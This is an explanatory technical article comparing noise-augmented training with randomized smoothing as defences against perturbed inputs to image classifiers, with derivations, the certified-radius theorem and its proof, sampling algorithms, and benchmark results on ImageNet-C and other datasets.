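# Noise-augmented training and randomized smoothing: two different defences against perturbed inputs

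## Two places to add random noise

Noise-augmented training and randomized smoothing both use random noise to make a machine-learning classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. Noise-augmented training adds noise to the examples from which the model learns. Randomized smoothing makes many noisy copies of each input the model has to classify, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common answer. Most of the research concerns images, where researchers combine the two methods so routinely that some papers give the pair a single name. Either method can be used without the other, but only randomized smoothing comes with a proof that a small enough change to the input cannot alter the answer.

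### Classifiers, perturbations and noise

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, whose output depends on the input and on many adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, the training algorithm runs the network on an example and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and classifying a new image takes a single run of the network.

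An image enters the network as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation is a second list of 3,072 numbers added to the first. Its ℓ2 size is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel value by the full 255 steps of its range, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the paper that gave smoothing its present name.

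Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ changes each entry of the input independently, by an amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. About two thirds of the changes are smaller than σ, but over thousands of entries they add up to a perturbation whose length is close to σ times the square root of the number of entries. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25, that length is roughly 14.

The length of a perturbation is a poor guide to how likely it is to cause an error. A random perturbation points in no particular direction because it is chosen without using any information about the model. An adversarial perturbation is chosen to cause an error, typically by using the network's own weights to find the small change that does the most harm. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) gives the expected length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 as 4.8. An adversarial perturbation of length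 0.15, about a thirtieth of that, reduced the accuracy of a network trained without noise to 12.86%.

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and may do. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses one that is typical for smoothing. The attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the clean image, and may choose any perturbation up to a given size, but cannot predict the noise that the defender draws afresh for each query.

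### One image through each procedure

Suppose the image is a photograph of a cat, and call the network f. Noise-augmented training at a training noise level α treats the photograph as an example to learn from:

1. Take the photograph from the training set along with its label, "cat".
2. Draw Gaussian noise of standard deviation α and add it to the pixels. Leave the label alone.
3. Run the network on the noisy photograph, compute the loss and adjust the weights to lower it.
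4. Do the same across the whole training set, again and again, normally with fresh noise each time the photograph comes round.
5. When training is over, stop adding noise. Answer a query with one ordinary run on the image as it arrives.

In symbols, with w for the weights, ℓ for the loss and N training examples, the procedure looks for weights that solve

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\,\alpha^2 I)}\big[\,\ell(f_w(x_i+\eta),\,y_i)\,\big]$$

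Implementations of noise-augmented training vary in small ways. The software package described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) adds noisy copies to the dataset, so the network trains on both the copies and the originals. Other implementations replace the originals with the noisy copies.

Randomized smoothing at a smoothing noise level β starts from a network that already exists, and the photograph is now a query:

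1. Freeze the weights. How the network came by them is irrelevant to the procedure.
2. Make n copies of the photograph, and add a separate draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to each copy.
3. Run the network on every copy and count how often each class comes up.
4. If one class leads by more than chance could plausibly explain, return it. If the vote is too close, decline to answer.

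If 83 of 100 noisy copies are classified as cat, 12 as dog and 5 as something else, the lead is large enough to answer "cat". A split of 52 for cat and 45 for dog is too close, at least under the setting that Cohen and colleagues use, which allows a wrong answer at most once in a thousand times. The classifier then declines to answer, which is called abstention.

The network f is the base classifier here, and the voting procedure approximates a second classifier, the smoothed classifier g:

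$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\,\beta^2 I)$$

The vote is only an approximation because nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network. The largest of them is the top-class probability, p_A. A larger sample of noisy copies gives a reliable lower limit on p_A, which determines a certified radius R, the size of perturbation up to which g's answer provably stays the same. For certification, Cohen and colleagues ran the network 100,000 times per image to estimate p_A, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photograph on 2019 hardware. Zargarbashi and colleagues use about 2,000 runs. A network that has only had noise-augmented training still needs just one run to classify an image.

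The two formulas put the noise in different places. Noise-augmented training puts it inside the loss, so after training it affects the classifier only through the learned weights. Randomized smoothing leaves the weights unchanged and uses noise each time the system answers a query. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) distinguishes point-based from region-based classification. An ordinary network is point-based, however much noise it was trained with, because its answer depends on the query alone, while a voting system is region-based because its answer depends on the network's outputs throughout a neighbourhood of the query.

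Noise-augmented training changes a model's weights, while randomized smoothing changes its decision rule. Noise-augmented training can start from an existing model, so the difference is not quite one between training from scratch and wrapping an existing model, as people sometimes describe it. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, started from an existing model for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They placed a small, separately trained noise-adding network in front of a ready-made network, Inception-v3. They then fine-tuned Inception-v3 on the noisy output for 20,000 steps instead of retraining it fully. This still counts as noise-augmented training because fine-tuning changes the weights.

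### Four measures of accuracy

Comparing the methods requires measuring more than one kind of accuracy, and much of the disagreement about noise as a defence arises because people measure different kinds.

Clean accuracy, which Lecuyer and colleagues call conventional accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test images that a system classifies correctly. It measures how useful the classifier is in ordinary conditions, but not how well it withstands attack. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) used a CIFAR-10 network that had 92% clean accuracy but less than 10% accuracy under a strong attack. For a smoothed classifier, "clean" means that the image is unperturbed when it arrives, before the system adds its own noise.

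To measure accuracy under random noise, the experimenter adds one draw of noise at a stated level to each test image and counts the correct answers. Ford, Gilmer and Cubuk (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of standard deviation 0.15. It classified 99.9% of its training images correctly, but only 77.5% of test images with the same level of noise. An ordinarily trained network scored 95% on clean test images. Accuracy under noise is informative about smoothing because a smoothed classifier only counts the answers that f gives on noisy copies. But it averages over directions, so it can be high even when an attacker can find a direction that causes an error.

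Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that a system still classifies correctly after a particular attack. The attack searches around each image for a perturbation within a size limit, such as 0.5, that makes the system misclassify it. Each misclassified perturbed image proves a failure, but the attack may miss failures that a better attack would find. Empirical robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the system classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation.

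That bound is tighter when the attack suits the system. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) measured empirical robust accuracy, which they call adversarial accuracy. They attacked unsmoothed networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most raises the loss and shrinks the perturbation back to the permitted size whenever it grows too large. For smoothed classifiers they used SmoothAdv, a version built to mislead the vote. This choice was sensible, but it means that a difference in empirical robust accuracy between a smoothed and an unsmoothed system may be partly due to the different attacks.

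Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r, counting abstentions as failures. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at radius 0.5 for a smoothed classifier with 67% clean accuracy. This is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, including attacks not yet invented. A certificate based on sampling has a small chance of being wrong (0.1% per image in that experiment). It applies only to perturbations within the stated ℓ2 size, which a rotation of a few degrees can easily exceed. Certificates of this kind are also sound but not complete, so an image without one may still be robust.

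Apart from sampling error, a smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its empirical accuracy under attack. Randomized smoothing gives no certified accuracy for a network that only has noise-augmented training, so evidence about that network's robustness has to come from attacks.

### Four systems

*Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (Pal and Sulam, 2023) uses α for the training noise level and β for the smoothing noise level. Most other papers use σ for both because they set the two equal. Separate symbols make it obvious that each level can be zero or positive, independently of the other, which gives four systems.

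Without noise in either place, the system is an ordinary network. Zantedeschi and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training noise alone as a defence and called it Gaussian data augmentation. Training noise alone also has uses outside security. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, alternate clean and noisy data during training to raise accuracy on clean images, noisy images and images unlike the training set, with no vote at the end. Cao and Gong tried smoothing alone. They trained a network in the standard way and took a majority vote over points drawn uniformly from a small cube around the query, but did not prove any guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues used noise at both stages, as did Cohen and colleagues.

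| System | Training noise | Smoothing noise | Answer to a query | Certified radius | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | α = 0 | β = 0 | One run | No | Ordinary network |
| Training noise only | α > 0 | β = 0 | One run | No | Zantedeschi and colleagues |
| Smoothing only | α = 0 | β > 0 | Vote | Possible, if the noise is Gaussian | Cao and Gong (uniform noise, no certificate) |
| Both | α > 0 | β > 0 | Vote | Possible | Cohen and colleagues |

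Few papers test all four. Liu and colleagues did, on CIFAR-10, although they added noise before every convolution layer of the network (a convolution layer applies the same small filter across the whole image) and averaged the network's scores instead of counting votes. Their design is related to the two recipes above, but their results do not transfer directly to noise added to the pixels.

### One name for two things

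The terminology is inconsistent and can mislead a reader about which of the four systems a result describes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) says that earlier authors suggest applying "randomized smoothing during training (noise augmentation)". This operation involves no vote and yields no certificate. Elsewhere, the same paper distinguishes augmentation during training from smoothing during inference, and attributes the guarantees to the inference phase. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses the phrase "training smoothing distribution" for noise added to training samples. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) lists the training procedure of Cohen and colleagues among those that build smoothing certificates into training, but that procedure is plain Gaussian augmentation and computes no certificate.

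Researchers also borrow the language of augmentation to describe smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it as combining a classifier with "a noise augmentation", by which they mean noise added at prediction.

Some papers loosely treat the two as one method. *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) presents training on noisy data as part of "the randomized smoothing method", and *Center Smoothing* (2021) calls it common practice in smoothing research. There is a practical reason for this. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that the guarantee formally holds for any base classifier f, but the certificates are usually of little use unless f classifies noisy inputs well, and noisy training is the usual way to get such an f. The training is still not a source of the guarantee, since, as Gao and colleagues write, "certification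 is a straightforward outcome of smoothing but not of noise augmentation".

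## What training on noisy copies does to a model

Noise-augmented training minimises a loss averaged over both the examples and the noise, whose level is α (usually written σ in papers that add noise only in training). A single noisy copy of an example gives a crude estimate of the average over the noise, but the errors from separate draws largely cancel over many passes through the data.

Because training minimizes an average loss, a noisy copy counts in proportion to how often the noise produces it, and failing on one copy in a million adds almost nothing to the loss. The clean image also has no special weight. At σ = 0.25, nearly every noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph lies about 14 units from the original, so training on noisy copies alone never includes the original or anything close to it. For this reason, many experimenters also train on some clean images.

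### The exact case: a linear model

For a linear model with squared error, a few lines of algebra give the effect of the noise exactly. The model predicts a number w·x, and its error on the clean input is r = y − w·x. Noise η changes the prediction by w·η, so the squared error on the noisy copy is

$$(r-w\cdot\eta)^2=r^2-2r\,(w\cdot\eta)+(w\cdot\eta)^2$$

Now average over the noise. The middle term disappears because the noise has mean zero. The entries of η are independent and each has variance σ², so the last term averages to σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²), which is σ²‖w‖². Therefore

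$$\mathbb E_\eta\big[(y-w\cdot(x+\eta))^2\big]=(y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

This holds at any noise level. The right-hand side is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares plus a penalty on large weights.

For w = (3, 4) and σ = 0.5, ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25 and the penalty σ²‖w‖² is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25. This is the variance the noise causes in the prediction, so a model with these weights that predicted every clean example perfectly would still have an average squared error of 6.25 on noisy copies.

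The penalty affects which inputs the model relies on. Suppose the two inputs always have the same value in the training data. The weights (3, 4), (7, 0) and (3.5, 3.5) then give identical predictions on clean data, but their penalties are 6.25, 12.25 and 6.125. Training with noise favours equal weights because independent errors in the two inputs partly cancel.

Training on noisy copies also shrinks the weights, which can make the model less accurate on clean inputs. With a single input x whose average square is 1, and a true relation y = 2x, training without noise gives w = 2. Training with σ = 0.5 minimises (2 − w)² + 0.25w², which gives w = 1.6. This second model does better on noisy inputs, but its predictions on clean inputs are a fifth too small.

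### Bishop's result for nonlinear models

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this to nonlinear models, on the condition that the noise is small. Tikhonov regularisation adds a penalty on a function's derivatives to the loss, so that smoother functions win. The argument starts from a Taylor expansion of the model's output around the clean input:

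$$f(x+\eta)= f(x)+\sum_i \eta_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\eta_i\eta_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}+O(\eta^3)$$

Substituting this into the squared error and averaging over the noise gives, up to order σ²,

$$\mathbb E_\eta\big[(f(x+\eta)-y)^2\big]\approx(f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\Big[\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2+(f(x)-y)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\Big]$$

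(Bishop puts a factor of ½ in front of the whole error. The paper also prints a further ½ on the second-derivative term, which looks like a slip but does no harm, because that term is about to drop out.)

The second-derivative term is awkward. It can be negative, so an algorithm that minimised this expression directly might drive it down without limit. Bishop credits Webb with deriving the expression earlier. What Bishop added was a proof that the awkward term does not matter at the minimum. Without noise, the best possible f(x) is the average of the labels y that occur at x. Small noise moves the best f away from that average by an amount of order σ². Averaged over the labels at x, then, f(x) − y is itself of order σ², and multiplying it by the σ² in front leaves something of order σ⁴. To order σ² only the penalty on the gradient remains:

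$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb E_x\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$$

For a linear model the gradient is w everywhere, which recovers the ridge penalty.

To order σ², the same function f minimises both losses, though the losses differ for other functions. The proof of this equivalence requires small noise, a large dataset and a model flexible enough to represent the average label at each point. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) derives the same penalty by assuming instead that the network fits its training points almost exactly, so that f(x) − y is close to zero at each of them. Either way, training favours a function that is flat around the data.

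Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability p given to the correct class, instead of squared error. Bishop also derived the penalty for this case, which weights the squared gradient of p by 1/(p(1 − p)). For the usual logistic output, the penalty is proportional to p(1 − p)‖∇a‖², where a is the raw score that the network turns into p. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so small noise makes the score less sensitive to changes in the input mainly where the network is undecided.

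The expansion can be badly wrong when the noise is not small. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for inputs above 0 and 0 otherwise, and the input is 0.1. Every derivative there is zero, so the expansion predicts that noise has no effect, but noise with σ = 0.25 pushes the input across the threshold about 34% of the time. Neural networks are smoother than a step, but the noise used in practice is far from small. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got their best results at about σ = 0.5, half the full range of a pixel. Bishop's theorem is a good guide to the direction of the effect, but I don't expect it to predict the size, or which real-world corruptions a noise-trained network can handle, so experiments are needed to determine both.

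### Noise, blur and weather: results from 2019 and 2020

Training on noisy copies produces an ordinary deterministic network, with no vote, abstention or certificate. The network has only learned to do well on average over random noise, so random corruptions are a fairer test of it than attacks. The standard benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression. The corruptions are not chosen to fool a particular model, so the benchmark measures average rather than worst-case performance.

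Some papers report plain accuracy. Others use the mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each of 15 corruptions by the error of AlexNet, a much older network, and averages the ratios. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, the convolutional network in most of these studies, scored 76.7 after ordinary training.

Three of the 15 corruption types are noise, including Gaussian noise. A network trained on Gaussian noise has in effect trained on part of the test, so a score that excludes the noise types is more informative. Results from before 2020 gave little reason to expect improvement on the other types. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on one corruption did not help with others, and in one case fine-tuning on one type of blur was not enough for other types.

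Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, leaving half of every batch clean. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Excluding the benchmark's noise corruptions, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so a good part of the improvement carried over to corruptions absent from training. The noise level also mattered. Drawing σ at random from five smaller values gave nearly the same overall accuracy, 49.2%, but only 45.2% when the noise corruptions were excluded.

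The noise can also be learned. A small second network generates noise that raises the classifier's loss as much as possible, while the classifier trains to lower it. The generator does not take the image as input and draws the noise for each pixel independently, so it searches for the most harmful kind of noise, a much weaker attack than the most harmful perturbation of one picture. Training this way brought ImageNet-C accuracy to 51.1%, or 47.7% with the noise corruptions excluded, so most of its advantage over plain Gaussian noise was on those corruptions. Consistent with this, the median length of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error was 39.0 for the ordinary network, 74.8 after Gaussian training and 136.7 after training on learned noise.

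The breakdown by corruption, as accuracy in percent averaged over the five severities, is uneven:

| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 65 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | 66 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 64 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 47 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27 | 38 | 37 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 43 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 40 |
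| Snow | 33 | 35 | 36 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | 46 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 44 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 70 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Elastic distortion | 45 | 50 | 49 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 62 |

Accuracy on the noise types roughly doubles. Training with Gaussian noise raises accuracy on pixelation, JPEG compression and two of the blurs by 8 to 11 points. Accuracy barely changes on snow, stays the same on brightness and contrast, and falls slightly on fog.

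Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, found a similar pattern with much smaller gains. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch and compared adding noise to the whole image with adding it inside a randomly placed square. Whole-image noise lowered the mean corruption error from 75.3 to 73.9, and patch noise lowered it to 71.4. Rusak and colleagues lowered the same measure from 77 to 64.

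The difference probably comes from the training recipe. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues required a minimum clean accuracy when choosing their settings, and used whole-image noise no stronger than σ = 0.1. Rusak and colleagues used noise about five times as strong, kept half the images clean, and started from a trained network. They report that training from scratch gave worse results. They also compared their method with that of Ford and colleagues, who had trained another network, Inception-v3, from scratch with noise on every image and raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same architecture at σ = 0.4 and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 49.5%. The two recipes differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

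Gontijo Lopes and colleagues also suggest why training with noise improves accuracy on some corruptions but not others. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, while natural images have most of their energy in broad, slowly varying patterns. Noise therefore swamps fine detail first, and a network trained on it learns to filter out fine detail. To test this, they added perturbations of one frequency at a time and measured the error. Networks trained with whole-image noise were insensitive to high frequencies but did badly on images that contained only high frequencies.

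That fits the table fairly well. Pixelation and JPEG compression mostly damage fine detail, which such a network hardly uses, while fog and low contrast alter the broad pattern that it now relies on more. In a version of the benchmark without extra JPEG compression, whole-image noise increased the error on fog by 7% and on contrast by 5%, compared with training without noise. Noise in patches leaves part of each image sharp, so fine detail remains useful. This kind of training reduced both errors slightly.

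### Newer vision models

These results come from older networks. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, have replaced ResNet-50 in much current work. They are often pretrained on very large datasets, and *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes this pretraining as a source of robustness in its own right. ImageNet-C is still a standard test, though, and noise training still helps on it.

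Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with one pass through noisy training images after every five passes through clean ones. Fine-tuning with Gaussian noise gave a lower error on corrupted images than fine-tuning on clean images alone (66.1% compared with 69.5%), even when noise corruptions were excluded from the test (64.3% compared with 67.2%). It also reduced the error from 55.9% to 53.8% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other unusual renditions of ImageNet's classes. ResNet-50 gained less from Gaussian noise (89.1% to 88.2% on corrupted images) and more from impulse noise, which turns random pixels fully on or off. Their ResNet-50 started with a far higher error than the one Rusak and colleagues used (roughly 61%), so only comparisons within the study are safe.

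Noise training keeps part of its benefit when combined with stronger methods. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of several image transformations, alone reduced the transformer's error on corrupted images to 62.4%, about twice the reduction from noise alone. Adding Gaussian noise to AugMix lowered the error further, to 60.8%.

In a smaller experiment, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found little or no transfer between noise and blur. It also used ViT-B/16, and fine-tuned separate copies on noisy or blurred images. ("Adversarial" in the title refers to these ordinary corruptions.) Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, and fine-tuning on noise likewise helped with noise. This is weak evidence against the transfer that Rusak and colleagues found, because the experiment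 used 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images, and its strongest noise was about half the level that worked best for them. It does suggest that transfer from noise to other corruptions depends on how the model is trained and may not appear after a light fine-tune.

### Accuracy on clean images

The linear example predicts some loss of clean accuracy, and several experiments found one. The size of the loss seems to depend on how much of the training is noisy:

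| Study and network | Noisy share of training | Clean accuracy, without → with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, Inception-v3 | Every image | 75.9% → 74.2% |
| Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Every image | 76.4% → 75.6% |
| Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Every image | 96.2% → 94.1% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Half of each batch | 76.1% → 75.9% |
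| Rusak and colleagues, Inception-v3 | Half of each batch | 77.2% → 77.9% |
| Wiemann and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | One epoch in six | 79.9% → 80.5% |

The rows also differ in noise level and training length, and fine-tuning may improve a network a little even without noise. But the pattern also appears within single studies. Wiemann and colleagues varied the frequency of noisy epochs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that more frequent noise could reduce clean accuracy while improving accuracy on corrupted images. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added noise in patches, which leaves part of every image clean, and reached 76.0% with ResNet-50 and 96.6% on CIFAR-10. This recovered half of the lost accuracy for ResNet-50 and more than all of it on CIFAR-10. Larger networks may also lose less accuracy, since the much deeper ResNet-200 lost none at σ = 0.1 and half a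 point at σ = 0.2.

### Language models

Researchers can't add Gaussian noise to text as they can to pixels, so they change random characters or words instead. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured how much this noise changes a language model's output distribution, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Noise-augmented training cut the average divergence under character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. Under word noise, the divergence started at 0.17 and barely changed.

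The same paper tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Training on character noise helped only against that kind of noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected just as well against character noise and also kept the models robust to word noise. The language-model figures measure consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to the clean and noisy versions of a question gets a perfect score.

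## What voting over noisy copies guarantees

Unlike noise-augmented training, voting over noisy copies makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the prediction. The proof applies to the smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that the base classifier f predicts most often on noisy copies of the input x.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x, with standard deviation σ in every direction. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to x only moves the centre of this cloud. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f's vote shares can't change much, whatever f is.

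### The theorem

The theorem uses the top-class probability p_A and the probability p_B of the runner-up class. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Cohen and colleagues proved that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ whose ℓ2 size is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

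With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R = 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If there are more classes and the runner-up gets 5% of the votes, R rises to about 0.73. Most papers use the two-class formula anyway, because a single probability is easier to estimate. The result is still valid, since p_B can never exceed 1 − p_A.

The theorem holds for any f, including a neural network of any design, a remote service that returns only labels, or even a function that is itself random. The formula doesn't depend on how f was trained, although a network trained without noise usually has a p_A too low to be useful. The noise level must stay the same for every input.

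In practice, the defender receives an image that someone may already have perturbed and computes R around that image. This works because distance is symmetric. If the original lies within R of the received image, g gives both the same answer.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The two-class proof assumes only that f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A. For a fixed perturbation δ, the smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies centred there. The worst case is therefore the f, consistent with this assumption, that returns A on the smallest share of those copies.

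1. Let S be the set of points where f returns A. Under the original Gaussian, S has probability p_A. We want the S that has the least probability under the shifted Gaussian.

2. Compare the two Gaussians at a point z. The ratio of the shifted density to the original one is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. It is small for points on the side away from δ, where the probability density falls by the largest factor when the cloud moves.

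3. The worst S therefore consists of the points with the smallest ratios, enough of them to make up probability p_A. Those points form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other S with the same probability has to swap part of the half-space for points beyond the boundary. Each swap keeps the original probability the same but raises the shifted one, because the ratio is higher beyond the boundary. (Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

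4. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. For the half-space to have probability p_A, its boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre by ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves the half-space with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

5. This is more than one half exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other f does at least as well as the half-space, so g keeps its answer for all such δ.

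In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.4 reduces the worst-case share of votes for A to Φ(1.28 − 0.8), about 68%. At length 0.64 the share falls to 50%.

With more than two classes, a second half-space on the far side of x gives an upper limit on the runner-up's share, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the two limits equal and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general formula.

### Tight for the worst f, loose for others

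The half-space is itself a possible f, so for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier is consistent with p_A and p_B and makes g change its answer. The formula is therefore tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. For a two-class linear classifier, R is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

For other classifiers, R can be far smaller than the true robust radius. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in one dimension, with σ = 1 and a classifier f that returns class 2 between −0.613 and 0.613 and class 1 everywhere else. At x = 0, 54% of noisy copies land in class 1, and the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1. But class 2's share is highest at x = 0, where the interval is centred on the input, so it never exceeds 46% at any x. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 everywhere, and no perturbation can change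 its answer. A low R can mean either that an input is fragile or that the two vote shares don't provide enough information to certify a larger radius.

The theorem's main advance over earlier guarantees was its tightness. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed smoothing under the name PixelDP. "DP" stands for differential privacy, which protects people's records in published statistics by adding enough noise that changing one record barely alters the probability of any output. PixelDP applies the inequalities that bound this effect to changes in an image rather than a record. Li and colleagues (2018) then derived a larger radius from Rényi divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are.

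The three guarantees use the same noise and the same votes but give different radii. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.20 with the differential-privacy formula, about 0.52 with the Rényi formula and 0.64 with the tight one. *Position* (2025), a paper on why certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, also describes the third approach as the best-performing.

### From vote counts to a certificate

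In practice the defender has only a sample of f's votes. Cohen and colleagues give two algorithms for using this sample, one that returns only a prediction and one that also returns a certified radius.

PREDICT takes the vote over n noisy copies. It then tests whether the two most common classes could be equally likely, in which case the votes between them would behave like tosses of a fair coin. If a split at least this lopsided would happen with probability 0.001 or less, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. When the top two classes receive 100 votes between them, the leading class needs at least 67.

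CERTIFY has four steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments) and guess that the most common class is g(x).
2. Run f on a large, fresh set of copies (100,000) and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit on p_A that is wrong with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). If not, abstain.

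The second set has to be fresh because the winning class may have come first partly by luck, and reusing the same votes would then overestimate its probability. The Clopper–Pearson method gives the lower limit, the smallest p_A that could plausibly have produced so many votes.

Sampling always reduces the radius somewhat. If 90% of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as A, the lower limit on A's probability is about 0.897, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. With 1,000 copies and the same 90%, the limit falls to about 0.867 and the radius to 0.56.

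The loss is worst when f is nearly always right. A classifier with top-class probability p gives that class for all n copies with probability pⁿ, so when all n copies agree, the lower limit on p is the value for which pⁿ = 0.001. For n = 200, this is 0.001^(1/200), or about 0.966. Since Φ⁻¹(0.966) is about 1.83, the certified radius cannot exceed about 1.83σ, even if f returns the same class for every input and the true radius is infinite.

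| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 200 | 0.966 | 1.83σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Using five hundred times as many copies only doubles the largest radius that can be certified. This limit is also why certified accuracy in published graphs often declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops abruptly to zero.

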